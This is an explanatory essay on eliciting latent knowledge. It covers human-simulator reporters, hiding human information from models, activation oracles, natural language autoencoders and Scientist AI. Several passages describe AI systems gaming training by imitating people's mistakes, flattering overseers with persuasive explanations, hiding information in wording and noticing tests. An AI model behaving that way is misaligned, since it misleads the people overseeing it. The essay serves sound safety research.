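Training adjusts the reporter R to reduce its total error,

L(R) = Σ ℓ(R(x), h(x)),

where x is a situation, h(x) is the person's answer and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch. If the training data contain only the first two situations in the table, both reporters match every answer and have the same error. If the third gets in by mistake, the simulator does better. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and miss a hidden picture in 20 of them. The direct translator disagrees with 20 labels and the simulator with none, so the training favours the simulator.

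Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that training might not produce a simulator. Translating might be the most natural way to answer, since the predictor has already done most of the necessary computation. But they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, and this one isn't guaranteed to. If the vault's search program relied on a human simulator, it would favour plans that fool people, even though the predictor had no information about people's judgment.

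### Hiding people from the model

One way to keep a model from predicting what people would say is to withhold information about people from it. Christiano considered this in 2021 in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information*. His "instrumental policy" is any way of doing well in training by gaming the score instead of answering honestly, such as the human simulator. He noted the connection with Kumar and Garrabrant's argument.

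A model with no information about people would have no existing model of humans to reuse. But Christiano thought some information about people would inevitably reach it, since anything people make contains evidence of how they think. For example, a retrosynthesis planner's training data show which reactions chemists considered worth running.

Even a predictor that knew nothing about people would not solve the problem, because the reporter would still learn about them from the human answers used to train it. To answer in human terms, it has to learn what those terms are and how people connect them with what they see. Christiano thought the answers would contain enough information to infer how people model the world. This makes it very hard to keep the whole system ignorant of its readers while teaching it to answer their questions.

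Testing whether a model contains no information about people is also hard. Developers could train a second model, an adversary, to extract facts about people from the first, and penalize the first whenever the adversary succeeds. If the adversary already has those facts, its success shows nothing about the first model. If it has too little time or computing power to learn them for itself, the first model might contain them in a form the adversary can't decode. Researchers can test for an ordinary secret by changing it and checking whether the model's internal state changes too, but they can't repeat the training in a world where people think differently. Garrabrant's hope of verifying that a system isn't modelling people would face the same problem.

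Christiano concluded that hiding information probably wasn't a good solution. He disliked relying on a fixed set of facts staying secret from an increasingly capable system, and preferred methods that would work even if the system had a good model of people. He conceded that hiding information defeated his particular arguments for why the problem was hard, and said he might return to it if everything else failed.

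The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest in early 2022 that drew 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. One proposal was to compress the predictor's internal state before passing it to the reporter, keeping enough information to answer questions but not enough to work out what a person would believe. The center's counterexample was a compressor that predicts what a person will believe, stores only that prediction, and discards the facts that an honest reporter would need. The center wasn't sure that a real compressor could do the necessary computation.

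Another proposal was to detect a human simulator by checking whether its internal workings help predict people's behaviour. This check could fail if those workings were scrambled enough. These counterexamples describe possible failures, but nobody has shown that they are likely.

### Oracles that answer questions about activations

Researchers have since trained language models to do something like the reporter's job for other language models. As a model processes text, each layer passes on long lists of numbers called activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a second model to take these numbers as input and answer questions about them in English.

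The oracle's prompt contains placeholder words followed by a question. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is an activation from the model under study, the researchers replace h with

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

which adds v after rescaling it to the length of h. They train the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. Some ask what instructions the other model received, and others ask yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it is positive. The rest ask the oracle to predict the words just before or after the ones the activations came from.

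Like the training that Christiano and colleagues found insufficient, this method uses questions with known answers in the hope that the oracle will also answer other questions honestly. But most of the correct answers come directly from the text or the instructions, so nobody has to judge a complicated situation to produce them. The training is therefore less likely to teach the oracle to imitate human mistakes.

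To check the oracle on information that isn't in the text, the researchers used models that others had trained to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever using it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. When a model had received a hidden instruction in code, the oracle identified it 59 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for the earlier method. The researchers also trained models on facts about imaginary people, then gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. The oracle correctly answered questions about details such as the person's favourite food about 14 per cent of the time with open models and 35 per cent with Claude Haiku 3.5.

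Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle often guesses wrong without indicating uncertainty. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples for each method. The results depended heavily on the form of the answer.

| Model under study | Oracle writes any answer | Oracle chooses from 20 words |
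|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

When the oracles could write anything, they often produced a word such as "secret" or "password", even when the correct word scored highest on the list. When they chose from the list, the most confident half of their choices were right at least nine times out of ten. Asking an oracle how confident it was didn't help. The Gemma-2-9B oracle gave its confidence as 100 per cent nearly every time.

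An auditor looking for an unknown secret has no list of candidates. Torrielli and colleagues found that the most reliable substitute for such a list was to ask the same question 20 times and count how often the most common answer came up. They also cite a study by Jakkli and colleagues in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers on safety tasks were too vague to check. Further training doesn't necessarily help, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that it can leave an oracle unable to detect particular concepts.

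### Descriptions that identify without describing

Planted secrets let researchers measure how often an oracle is right about things they already know. For everything else, they need a check that doesn't require knowing the answer. Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest had suggested rewarding a reporter if another model could use its answers to guess the predictor's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built something similar at Anthropic, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

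A model called the verbalizer reads an activation h and writes a description z. Another model, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces

‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²,

the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. Nobody has to label the descriptions. But nothing in the formula requires readable English either, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. Its knowledge of how to write for people therefore came from language models trained on human text.

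The descriptions can help researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions indicated that it was representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

The researchers also tested some descriptions by editing them. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyming couplet about a hungry animal, the description mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit details to mouse ones, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model switched to the new rhyme. This is better evidence than a plausible description because it shows that the information affected what the model wrote.

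Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four verbalizers that Anthropic had released. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in their descriptions had no support in the source text or contradicted it. One text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a Qwen verbalizer's description listed Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. A separate language model that was shown only a description could still pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time.

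These figures may overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the model. A language model graded each claim against the text, not the activations, so a correct report that Opus 4.6 was planning to use "rabbit" could count as unsupported because the word hadn't appeared yet. This explains the invented names less well. When Lek and colleagues trained their own verbalizers, unsupported claims and bad writing increased as the reconstructions improved. They slowed the increase with a different reward, which models the whole range of activations that a description could fit.

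The reconstructor learns alongside the verbalizer, so even a false detail can help it identify an activation. If the verbalizer tends to write "Ellis" for a certain kind of activation, the reconstructor can learn what "Ellis" indicates, whether or not anyone of that name appears in the text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests only whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation. A fingerprint likewise identifies a person without describing her. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Simple classifiers applied directly to the activations were still better at detecting particular properties.

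The Alignment Research Center had objected to the contest proposal because a reporter could pass information to the other model through its wording. Misleading details that help the reconstructor are a mild version of this. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the score from the verbalizer's own reconstructor with that from an independent one, which could not have learned the same private associations.

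Some claims cannot be compared with a known answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to look for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, but they note that nobody can observe whether it did. They could only check that such descriptions were more common for test conversations than for real ones, and that making a test more realistic made them less common.

### A world model that answers questions

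In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a different division, which they call Scientist AI. A world model generates theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Neither part is supposed to have goals or take actions.

The world model gives more weight to theories that fit the data and are short to state. The inference machine should then average over all of them:

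P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, T) · P(T | data),

where the sum is over theories T. Suppose two theories about a new drug are equally well supported, and one puts the risk of a dangerous reaction at 90 per cent and the other at 10. The answer should be 50 per cent, whereas an ordinary network might settle on one theory and ignore the other. Nobody can add up every possible theory, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to approximate the result.

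The reporter in the SmartVault learns from people's answers, so it can improve its score by imitating their mistakes. The inference machine would instead learn largely from artificial examples generated by the theories, so it would gain no advantage from imitating a person who is wrong about the drug. It would still need a way to connect the reader's words with the theories, which would consist of statements about things in the world and what causes what. People could read those statements directly if they used familiar concepts. If the best theories used unfamiliar ones, someone would have to build a translator and would face the same difficulty as before.

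Scientist AI would have some knowledge of people, since Bengio and colleagues want it to explain human behaviour and judge whether actions proposed by other AI systems would harm anyone. They warn that someone could use it to write propaganda tailored to its audience. For safety, they rely on its lack of goals and on a separate check that blocks dangerous answers. Its explanations would begin with a summary, and a person or another AI could ask for the justification of each step, much as doctors typed WHY to MYCIN. Scientist AI is still a research plan. The methods for generating theories have worked only on short theories about particular subjects, and nobody has tried them at the scale of leading AI systems.

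### What a reader can still check

Using a separate model to explain a solver's results mostly moves the human model into the explainer instead of removing it. Suppose the transit system that had no model of the engineers passes its 1,000 designs to a second model that writes the presentations. If developers train the second model on the engineers' approval, it could learn to make bad designs look good. The engineers might then make as many mistakes as they did when a single system flattered them.

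But the presentations can't change the designs, so the engineers can now ignore the presentations and examine the designs directly. Their judgment is then as reliable as it was with the ignorant system. When one system does everything, it may have chosen the designs themselves to please the engineers, and ignoring the presentation doesn't undo that.

This advantage depends on keeping the engineers' reactions away from the solver. If developers retrain the solver on which designs the engineers approved, it will start learning what the engineers like. Selection can have a similar effect without retraining. If a program generates a million designs and keeps the 1,000 with the most persuasive presentations, the surviving designs will include many whose faults are easy to conceal. The SmartVault has the same weakness, because its search program chooses plans by how people will judge them.

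For the chemist with the seven-step route, an ignorant planner and a separate interface model would leave several claims to check.

| Claim in the explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| This is the route the planner proposed | A program compares the molecules in the two versions |
| Each step is chemically plausible | A chemist examines the steps without the explanation |
| The route works | A chemist runs it in the laboratory |
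| The planner chose step four for the stated reason | A researcher changes the factor named in the explanation and sees whether the planner still chooses the step |

The first three checks don't require anyone to trust the interface model. The fourth is harder. If the explanation attributes step four to a cheap catalyst, a researcher can raise the catalyst's price in the planner's data and rerun the planner. If the planner still chooses the step, the price probably wasn't the deciding factor. If it chooses another, the explanation has passed one test, though it may have left out other factors. The test requires changing only the price, which is easy for a number in a table but much harder for something spread across a network's activations.
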